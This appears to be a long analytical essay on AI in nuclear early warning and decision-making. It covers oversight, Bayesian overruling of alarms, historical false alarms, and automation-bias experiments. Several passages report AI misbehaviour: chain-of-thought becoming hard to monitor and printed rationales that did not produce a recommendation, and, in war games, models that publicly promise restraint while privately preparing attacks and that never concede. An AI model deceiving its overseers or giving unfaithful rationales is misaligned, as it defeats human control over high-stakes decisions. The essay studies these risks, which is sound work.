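The obvious way to learn how a model reached a recommendation is to read its "chain of thought", the reasoning that many language models write out before their answer. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that researchers at Anthropic expect this method to become less useful, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down as they grow more capable. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written chain of thought. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may therefore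 print a rationale beneath each military option even though that rationale did not produce its recommendation.

Researchers can also look inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces an answer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Lindsey's team once aimed to explain a model's mechanisms in full, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

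Anthropic's researchers have tools that translate part of a model's internal activity into readable text, and the company uses monitors based on these tools to check models in use. But Lindsey reports that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In a command centre, such a monitor might reveal that a model was treating a real crisis as an exercise, but if it raised no alarm, staff could not conclude that the model's advice was sound.

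Lindsey also describes using interpretability to investigate misbehaviour after the event. Investigators can spend far more time on this than a commander who needs an answer during a crisis. The laboratories' own researchers already have access to the model's internals, but a commander would depend on the supplier for it.

Even a perfect account of how a model got from its data to its answer could not show that the data were true. If the radar data come from a decoy, the software may reason without error and still give a false warning. For a single urgent claim, such as one about a ship's contents, access to the original evidence is likely to help a decision-maker more than access to the model's activations.

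### Overruling a machine that is usually right

An officer may have grounds to disagree with the software even without being able to inspect it or check every source. Probability theory can show how much weight the disagreement deserves.

Suppose a warning system is right 98 per cent of the time and an officer is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not an attack is under way. Their errors are independent. Beforehand, an attack is as likely as not. The system reports an attack, and the officer thinks there is none.

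One of them must be wrong. The probability that the system has erred and the officer has not is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018. The probability of the reverse is 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098. So, given that they disagree,

probability that the officer is right = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 15.5%

Anyone who cared only about accuracy would always side with the machine. An officer who kept overruling it would be wrong more than five times as often as right, and would soon have a poor reputation.

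But the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let L be the cost of launching when there is no attack, and W the cost of waiting when the attack is real. Launching carries an expected cost of 0.155 × L, and waiting carries one of 0.845 × W. Waiting is therefore the better choice if

L / W > 0.845 / 0.155 ≈ 5.4

The officer should prevail if a wrongful launch is more than about 5.4 times as harmful as wrongly waiting, even though the officer is probably mistaken about the attack. A state whose submarines would survive an attack seems to meet that condition easily, since a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. The leaders of a state that expected to lose its entire force might reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

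The example also makes the machine's warnings look more reliable than they would be, because it assumes that attack and no attack are equally likely, when real attacks are far rarer than false alarms. Nobody can test the 98 per cent success rate against real nuclear attacks either, so the true figure might be lower, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

One could build the officer's caution into a rule, under which a warning counts only if the system and the officer agree. With the same accuracy figures, the possible rules perform as follows:

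| Who must report an attack | False alarms when there is no attack | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 2% | 2% |
| Officer alone | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| Either one | 11.8% | 0.2% |

Requiring the officer and the sensor to agree makes false alarms ten times rarer and missed attacks about six times more common. The figures would be the same if a second sensor of equal accuracy replaced the officer, and that could work well for sorting real tracks from false ones. But a person may also know about things that no sensor records, such as a phone call with the other government an hour earlier. Someone also has to decide how bad each mistake would be, which is a political judgement that more data cannot settle.

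All these results depend on the officer having independent information. If the officer sees only the system's own display, an objection may be no evidence of a false alarm. The odds of an attack then stay at 49 to 1, and waiting makes sense only if wrongly launching is more than 49 times as bad as wrongly waiting. If the officer and the system share only some of their data, so that the officer catches 30 per cent of the system's false alarms instead of 90, an objection is right about 6 per cent of the time.

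A second source of evidence helps much more than seniority. A general has more authority to stop the process, but rank does not add evidence. If a general who is right 95 per cent of the time replaces the officer, the general's objection is correct only about 28 per cent of the time. If instead a second officer with a separate sensor and the same 90 per cent accuracy joins the first, and both see no attack, they are right about 62 per cent of the time, so together they can outweigh the machine.

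An engineer who wants the most accurate warning system will use data fusion to combine readings from every sensor, but each sensor added to the system leaves one fewer for checking it independently. The fused system may be better than any of its predecessors and still leave its operators with less reason to contradict it. An adversary that learned how to deceive the system would also deceive the people who depend on it.

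### Language models as nuclear advisers

A warning eventually proves right or wrong, so one can at least define an accuracy rate for the system that issued it. Advice about how to respond is harder to score, because experts disagree about the best choice and nobody learns what the alternatives would have led to. Researchers have therefore measured what language models recommend and how consistently.

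*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, run by researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis or war. The rest are split equally between arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme and deciding whether to seek nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying which real country made the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

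In the escalation scenarios, each model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, chose one of the two nuclear options least often, in 8 per cent of its answers. GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23 per cent, though almost all of its nuclear answers were threats. Google's Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also chose not to escalate most often, in 58 per cent.

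The eight models rarely recommended nuclear strikes, but 27 of the 28 possible pairs differed significantly in their advice on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether to seek nuclear weapons. An official who approves a model because it seems cautious about arms control has therefore learned little about the advice it would give in a war. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear choices for three models.

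The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on a third of the prompts no option received more than three of the five. Some of this variation came from the method, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation in the output. But a commander who asks once sees one confident recommendation and its rationale, and does not learn that asking again might produce a different one.

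These percentages are not estimates of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. The scenarios leave out present-day alliances, and the models had to choose from a fixed list of options and could not ask for more information. The benchmark also does not define correct answers. Different advice for North Korea and France might be a bias or a sensible response to their different positions, and the researchers say they cannot tell which from their design.

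In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the Cold War, in multi-turn games. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. A model could therefore promise restraint while preparing to attack. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear launch. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action had been changed knew that it was an accident.

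Payne found that the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, did not hold the models back. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to make concessions or withdraw, although they had options to do so. If a model with this tendency drafted a president's options, it might leave out any way to back down. The experiment did not test that, because the models only chose from a list that Payne had written.

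Deadlines changed the results sharply. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline but lost all three games with a deadline. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with a deadline. Three games per condition is very little evidence, but the reversal is a reason to test an adviser under time pressure before relying on how it behaved in calm conditions.

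The simulation looks more alarming than the benchmark, and the difference in design probably explains much of the gap. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation. Payne's models were leaders in a long contest against an active opponent, and every game ended with a winner. A model trying to win such a game may escalate where an adviser answering one question would not. Payne's games also had no human players, so they cannot show whether people in the same role would have been more restrained.

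Earlier studies had similar findings. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional countries in a wargame, and most escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. The study drew attention to the problem, but its models are now several generations old, so it is mainly of historical interest. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China conflict that included no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices. Touchent later found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

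Newer models have been released since the 2026 experiments, including the Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra that Lindsey discusses. They might be more consistent or more restrained, but being better at solving problems does not show that they are, and the old percentages should not be applied to them. Jensen and colleagues recommend methods that would suit any new model: repeating each question, shuffling the options, changing the countries, and checking whether the list of options omits answers the model would otherwise give. A military staff could do much of this before showing a commander a recommendation, so that the commander would see the range of answers instead of only one.

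Neither of the 2026 experiments included a person who received the model's advice and then decided. A test of effective control would give some officers a model's recommendation and others only the underlying evidence. It would include cases where the recommendation is wrong and count how often each group notices.

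## Nuclear false alarms and what stopped them

Warning systems have often given their crews false reports of attack, and declassified records show how some crews decided whether to believe them. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 at which duty officers assessed a possible threat to North America. Four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The next level of conference, which includes the president, had never been held.

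On 3 October 1979 a radar on the US west coast reported with "high confidence" that a missile from a submarine would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), then a White House military aide, described in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* how he listened to the call and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. No second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing, so the duty officer did not call in the defence secretary. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. A few weeks earlier another radar had correctly reported a track with high confidence, but the object was space debris.

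### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive gives the number as 1,400 missiles. More than 200 appeared to be submarine missiles already in flight, which can arrive in 15 minutes or less. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

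The attack was a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. Its designers had meant it to resemble a Soviet attack, so NORAD's staff could not see at once that it was false. But satellites and some radars also sent data to SAC and the Pentagon without routing it through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the sensors were working normally and had detected nothing. The memos by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, say that officials took less than six minutes to establish that the attack was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight.

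Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the software was for testing NORAD's computers and nobody could explain why it moved to the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure after months of work. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

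The extent of the alert is also in dispute. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter at the time that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. Although Brown had a motive to reassure the president, he also had the operational records.

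### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles, followed by 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

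Hart and Goldwater explain why the crews soon stopped believing their screens. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and each command post saw something different. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending.

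The crews recognised the error within minutes, but the alert lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference set off its own emergency procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, engineers reproduced the fault while looking for its cause. Software installed to catch the fault missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. It was only after this second alarm that SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

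Officials disagreed about how dangerous this had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, and that starting the engines was a prudent precaution to save the bombers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, said the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The danger depended partly on how the Soviet Union would have reacted to the American alert, which nobody in Washington could know.

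Brown sounded more worried in private. In a secret memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he called the situation "very serious" and feared that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), he also drafted answers for the public, in which he said that human safeguards would catch every false alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan later criticised such confidence, arguing that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarm had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

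One well-known story may be about either alarm. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reportedly woke to a 3 a.m. call about 250 Soviet missiles and then heard that there were 2,200. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third caller told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date better fits the hour and the jump in missile numbers, which went from 200 to 2,020 in that alarm. The story comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski.

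### September 1983: Petrov and the satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow where officers checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one ICBM, then four more. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) says the system rated the warning's reliability as "high". Soviet radars could give leaders about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30.

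Petrov told his commanders that the alarm was false because he had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, he distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. If radar gave only 15 minutes' warning, it could not have detected missiles during the first half of their flight, so the radar evidence was weak at first. Petrov therefore relied mainly on an assumption about American strategy. That assumption could have led him to dismiss a real attack by a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership.

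Sunlight probably caused the alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor, where it would have registered as rocket exhaust. Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to reduce interference from sunlight. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the bases from a different direction.

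NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* repeats the popular account that Petrov's decision may have prevented a nuclear war, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that nobody would have launched on that information. Petrov was several levels below the leadership and could neither order nor stop a launch, and alerts went up the chain of command automatically. Podvig said leaders would first have issued a preliminary command and would have ordered missiles to fire only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

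Podvig (2003) gives a further reason for doubt in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*. The Soviet military designed its warning system to detect a massive attack and never treated launching on warning as its main option. However, Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, had earlier written that the launch arrangements that night were unclear and that Petrov seemed to be under pressure to act. The evidence supports a smaller claim than the popular one, namely that if Petrov had confirmed the attack, he would have removed one safeguard among several during one of the tensest years of the Cold War.

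### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like an American Trident missile fired from a submarine, which might have reached Moscow in 10 to 15 minutes. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for communicating with the nuclear forces, for the first time. The alarm ended when radar showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The rocket fell into the Arctic sea about 24 minutes after its launch.

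Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. Satellites gave them little help. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes radars that could detect missiles launched from the Norwegian Sea, but satellites that watched only missile bases on American territory. The satellites could show that no missiles had left those bases, which would have been evidence against a massive attack, but they could not show what had been launched near Norway.

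Russia has published no inquiry comparable to the American reports, and Yeltsin's remark does not show that he considered launching, although writers often call this the most dangerous false alarm since the Cold War. Podvig's account of Soviet doctrine suggests that a single missile would not have been enough to prompt a launch, but he was describing how the system worked in general, not what happened that morning.

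### What an alarm is worth

In all four cases people compared the alarm with other evidence, including their sense of how likely an attack was. Probability theory shows why that matters so much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning system catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. If p is the chance of an attack on a given day, then

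probability that an alarm is genuine = 0.999p / [0.999p + 0.00001 × (1 − p)]

On a calm day, with p at 1 in 10 million, an alarm is genuine about 1 per cent of the time. In a severe crisis, with p at 1 in 1,000, it is genuine about 99 per cent of the time. The machine and the alarm are identical in both cases, so an officer who knows only the machine's accuracy cannot tell whether to believe the alarm.

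Now suppose that a second sensor is equally accurate and that an alarm counts only if both sensors report an attack. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days. If the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, that happens once in a million days. The results are very different:

| Chance of attack that day | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Second sensor repeats one in ten false alarms |
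|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 99.9% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | more than 99.99% | 99.9% |

Even if the second sensor repeated only one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms, an alarm from both on a calm day would be no more likely to be real than false.

Real warning systems have done much worse than the invented one. If each threat assessment conference counts as an alarm, the American system produced four false alarms in 18 months, or one every 137 days. At that rate, only about one in 70,000 alarms on a calm day would be genuine, and about 12 per cent of alarms in a crisis. The officers could dismiss the alarm because they did not have to rely on it alone.

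A crisis may also produce more false alarms, for example because forces are moving or sensors have been damaged. If the invented system's false-alarm rate rose tenfold in a crisis, the 99 per cent figure would fall to 91 per cent. Nobody can measure the daily chance of attack either. Estimating it requires political judgement, and any software that displays a probability of attack must contain such an estimate.

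### When one model combines the sensors

American and Soviet engineers paired infrared satellites with radar to get independent evidence of an attack, since sunlight reflecting off clouds should not trigger false alarms in both. Repeated reports from one sensor are much weaker evidence than agreement between the two. If Forden and colleagues are right, all five missiles reported to Petrov were sunlight reflecting off clouds, and because the reports shared a cause, the fifth added very little to the first.

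An AI model that combines infrared and radar data could remove this independence even if both sensors work perfectly. If the model's own errors caused a false alarm on one day in a million, only about 9 per cent of calm-day alarms would be genuine, as with the partly dependent sensors, and adding ten more sensors would not help. The June 1980 failure was of this kind, because the satellites, the radars and NORAD's main computer were all correct but a device that prepared the outgoing messages was not. The crews could recognise the error because some sensor data reached them without passing through that device.

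Fusion could still be an improvement. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false alarms by combining sensor readings and to confirm real threats faster. In the example, a model that gave one false alarm in a million days would be ten times better than a single sensor, but far worse than two sensors whose readings reached the officer separately. A separate model for each sensor would help only if the models made different mistakes, and models trained on the same simulated attacks might not.

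An enemy could also deliberately cause a shared error. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that specially altered data could make neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI, misidentify an object with high confidence. Such an attack on a fusion model could corrupt the combined picture without tampering with every sensor.

Testing cannot easily show that shared errors are rare enough. An error that occurs once in a million days would take about 2,700 years to appear, on average. Engineers can run millions of simulated days instead, but the simulation includes only the faults that someone thought to put in. They therefore have to argue for independence mostly from the design, for instance from its use of sensors that rely on different physics, separate software and separate communication lines.

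### What AI would have changed

AI would probably have helped most in 1995. Norway's notice of the rocket launch was already in Russia, and software that matched radar tracks against announced launches could have found it in seconds if someone had entered it. Without the notice, a model trained to recognise missiles by their flight might have mistaken the rocket for a Trident, as the radar crews did, and given that identification a high confidence score.

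In June 1980, software could easily have flagged the error when 220 reported missiles had supposedly landed without anyone noticing. Agahi suggests using AI to look for patterns that indicate faulty equipment. But an AI model in NORAD's main computer would have missed the error, which arose after the data left that computer. An AI system that summarised incoming messages at SAC might even have made things worse by removing the jumps in the numbers that helped the crews recognise the fault.

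The November 1979 scenario would have been harder for a model that received only NORAD's data, because it would have trained partly on simulated attacks like this one. A model that also received the direct sensor feeds could have detected immediately that they contradicted NORAD's data. But officers noticed the contradiction within a minute, so AI could have saved at most the few minutes they then took to confirm it.

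In 1983 a model trained on years of satellite images might have recognised sunlight on clouds, but the Soviet satellites had only just entered full service and the examples it needed did not yet exist. Forden and colleagues note that Russia later collected a large database of such natural effects. A new AI system would have the same difficulty with its first unfamiliar event, so it would be sensible to distrust it as Petrov distrusted his new equipment. Programmers could have written Petrov's rule about five missiles into the software, but the software would then have applied it even if the Americans had changed their strategy.

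### What four successes can prove

None of the four alarms led to a launch, but that is weak evidence that the safeguards were reliable. If each alarm had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, there would have been a 66 per cent chance of avoiding war all four times. A false alarm that led to nuclear war would probably not have been followed by a Senate report or an interview with the duty officer, so alarms that people stopped are overrepresented in the record.

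The record also has more ordinary gaps. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no log of false warnings caused by its computers or communications equipment, although its staff thought there were two or three a year. The American documents are much fuller than the Soviet and Russian ones. None of the four alarms came during a war between nuclear powers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that low tension made officers sceptical from the start in November 1979. They might have been less sceptical if conventional missiles had been hitting their bases for a week.

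The successes also cannot show how well people distinguish false alarms from real ones, because every alarm so far has been false. An officer who dismissed them all without checking would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem when they asked whether the crews of June 1980, who handled the stray data well, could have recognised a real attack that followed it.

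## What happens to people who only monitor

The American crews who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had plenty of practice. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences at which officers judged a possible threat, about one every four days. Software that settled most of these cases by itself would make the officers' job easier but leave them with only the hardest cases and little recent practice.

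People who only monitor automation are likely to lose awareness and skill, so they are slow or wrong when they must take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. An officer who is formally in the loop can still have this problem, because "out of the loop" here refers to a person's state of mind, not their authority.

### How a monitor loses touch

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

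Attention fails first. Experiments show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Plants use alarms for this reason, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system is broken, and people stop checking equipment that has worked for a long time. Some managers make operators keep a log to force them to look, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

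The operator's understanding of the situation also becomes outdated. Someone who controls a process by hand has a running sense of what it is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge reported that operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire this sense. An operator who has only been monitoring lacks it when they suddenly have to take over, and they may not have time to build it, because a missile could arrive in the same 15 to 30 minutes.

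Skill fades too. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice and be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from clumsy corrections. Operators also lose the knowledge they need to diagnose unusual faults, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand. A warning centre could similarly come to rely on analysts who once read separate radar and infrared data and can compare a fused picture with their own judgement. Recruits who have only ever seen the fused picture would be unable to make that comparison.

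These losses matter most when the operator has to take over. Automation tends to hand over control when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. The automatic system may also have hidden the fault by correcting for it until it no longer could, so that the operator learns of it only when it is already serious.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this account in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise, and studied what happened when it failed. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive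 thinking, because people who merely receive answers do not build the same picture of the situation as people who work them out. The experiment supports the claim about stale awareness, but it could not test the loss of professional skills, which takes far longer than a laboratory session.

### Missing a fault, trusting too much and trusting too little

Monitors can fail in different ways, and a cure for one failure can make another worse.

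Sometimes nobody notices that anything is wrong. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the automation correctly carried out an instruction the crew did not realise they had given.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much, and researchers divide the errors it causes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person fails to act on a problem because the machine has raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong output, sometimes despite evidence against it.

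The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Encouraging the crew to overrule the computer more readily would not have helped.

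### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The main military example of excessive trust is the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. An established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings made the error more likely to be fatal.

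In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The aircraft was returning to Kuwait on 23 March 2003 when the Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The battery also lacked the communications that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace.

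The crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised recognising generic threats more than recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot battery mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later said the system operated largely automatically, in a way suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, so nearly every aircraft the software could misclassify was friendly.

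The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence to contradict the machine, so the case is not purely one of automation bias, as writers often claim. A more sceptical crew with the same broken signal and poor communications would still have had to guess, within a minute, whether a missile was about to hit them. The crew's commanders had also taught them to trust the system, so their excessive trust came partly from instruction. Choosing more independent-minded operators would have solved only part of the problem.

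### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the broadest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. They showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

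Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's AI background increased, measured by a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answers 20 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's recommendation. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with moderate scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they come to understand its limits as they learn more.

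The curve is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. Changing an answer was often right, so the fall from 25 to 16 per cent could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, and familiarity and experience made up four-fifths of the score.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent, though these percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of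 following the advice when it was wrong, and civilians about 18 per cent.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably misleading. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, close to the 524 that the design would produce if every easier round with AI advice counted. About half of those, or 258, should have contained correct advice, and the study counts 229 rejections of it. That count probably includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it, since it is hard to believe that cadets distrusted nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. The experiment therefore provides very little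 evidence about aversion, though it provides a fair amount about excessive trust.

The cadets' training may explain their advantage, as the researchers suggest, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets also did much better in practice, getting 77 per cent correct against the civilians' 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

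For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used to select targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

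That result counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. But the experiment compared willingness to approve a strike, so it cannot show whether participants trusted either source too much. Practice may also differ from the experiment. The study mentions reports that Israeli operators approved targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quoted that passage and wondered whether people behave differently under scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about Lavender were probably wrong and that its use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

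Officers' stated attitudes also suggest caution. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more for strategic decisions if it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, left some control to people and came under international oversight. The survey did not test whether they would spot a wrong recommendation.

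The experiment closest to nuclear decision-making comes from an undergraduate thesis by Tao, summarised in *AI-nuclear integration*. Its 113 participants judged five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea in under two minutes each. They saw 25 warning indicators and, in two of the three groups, a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended striking first.

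Among participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched a nuclear strike, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI make an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis. The groups were small (the percentages fit 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44), and most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so some of the effect may come from receiving confident advice of any kind.

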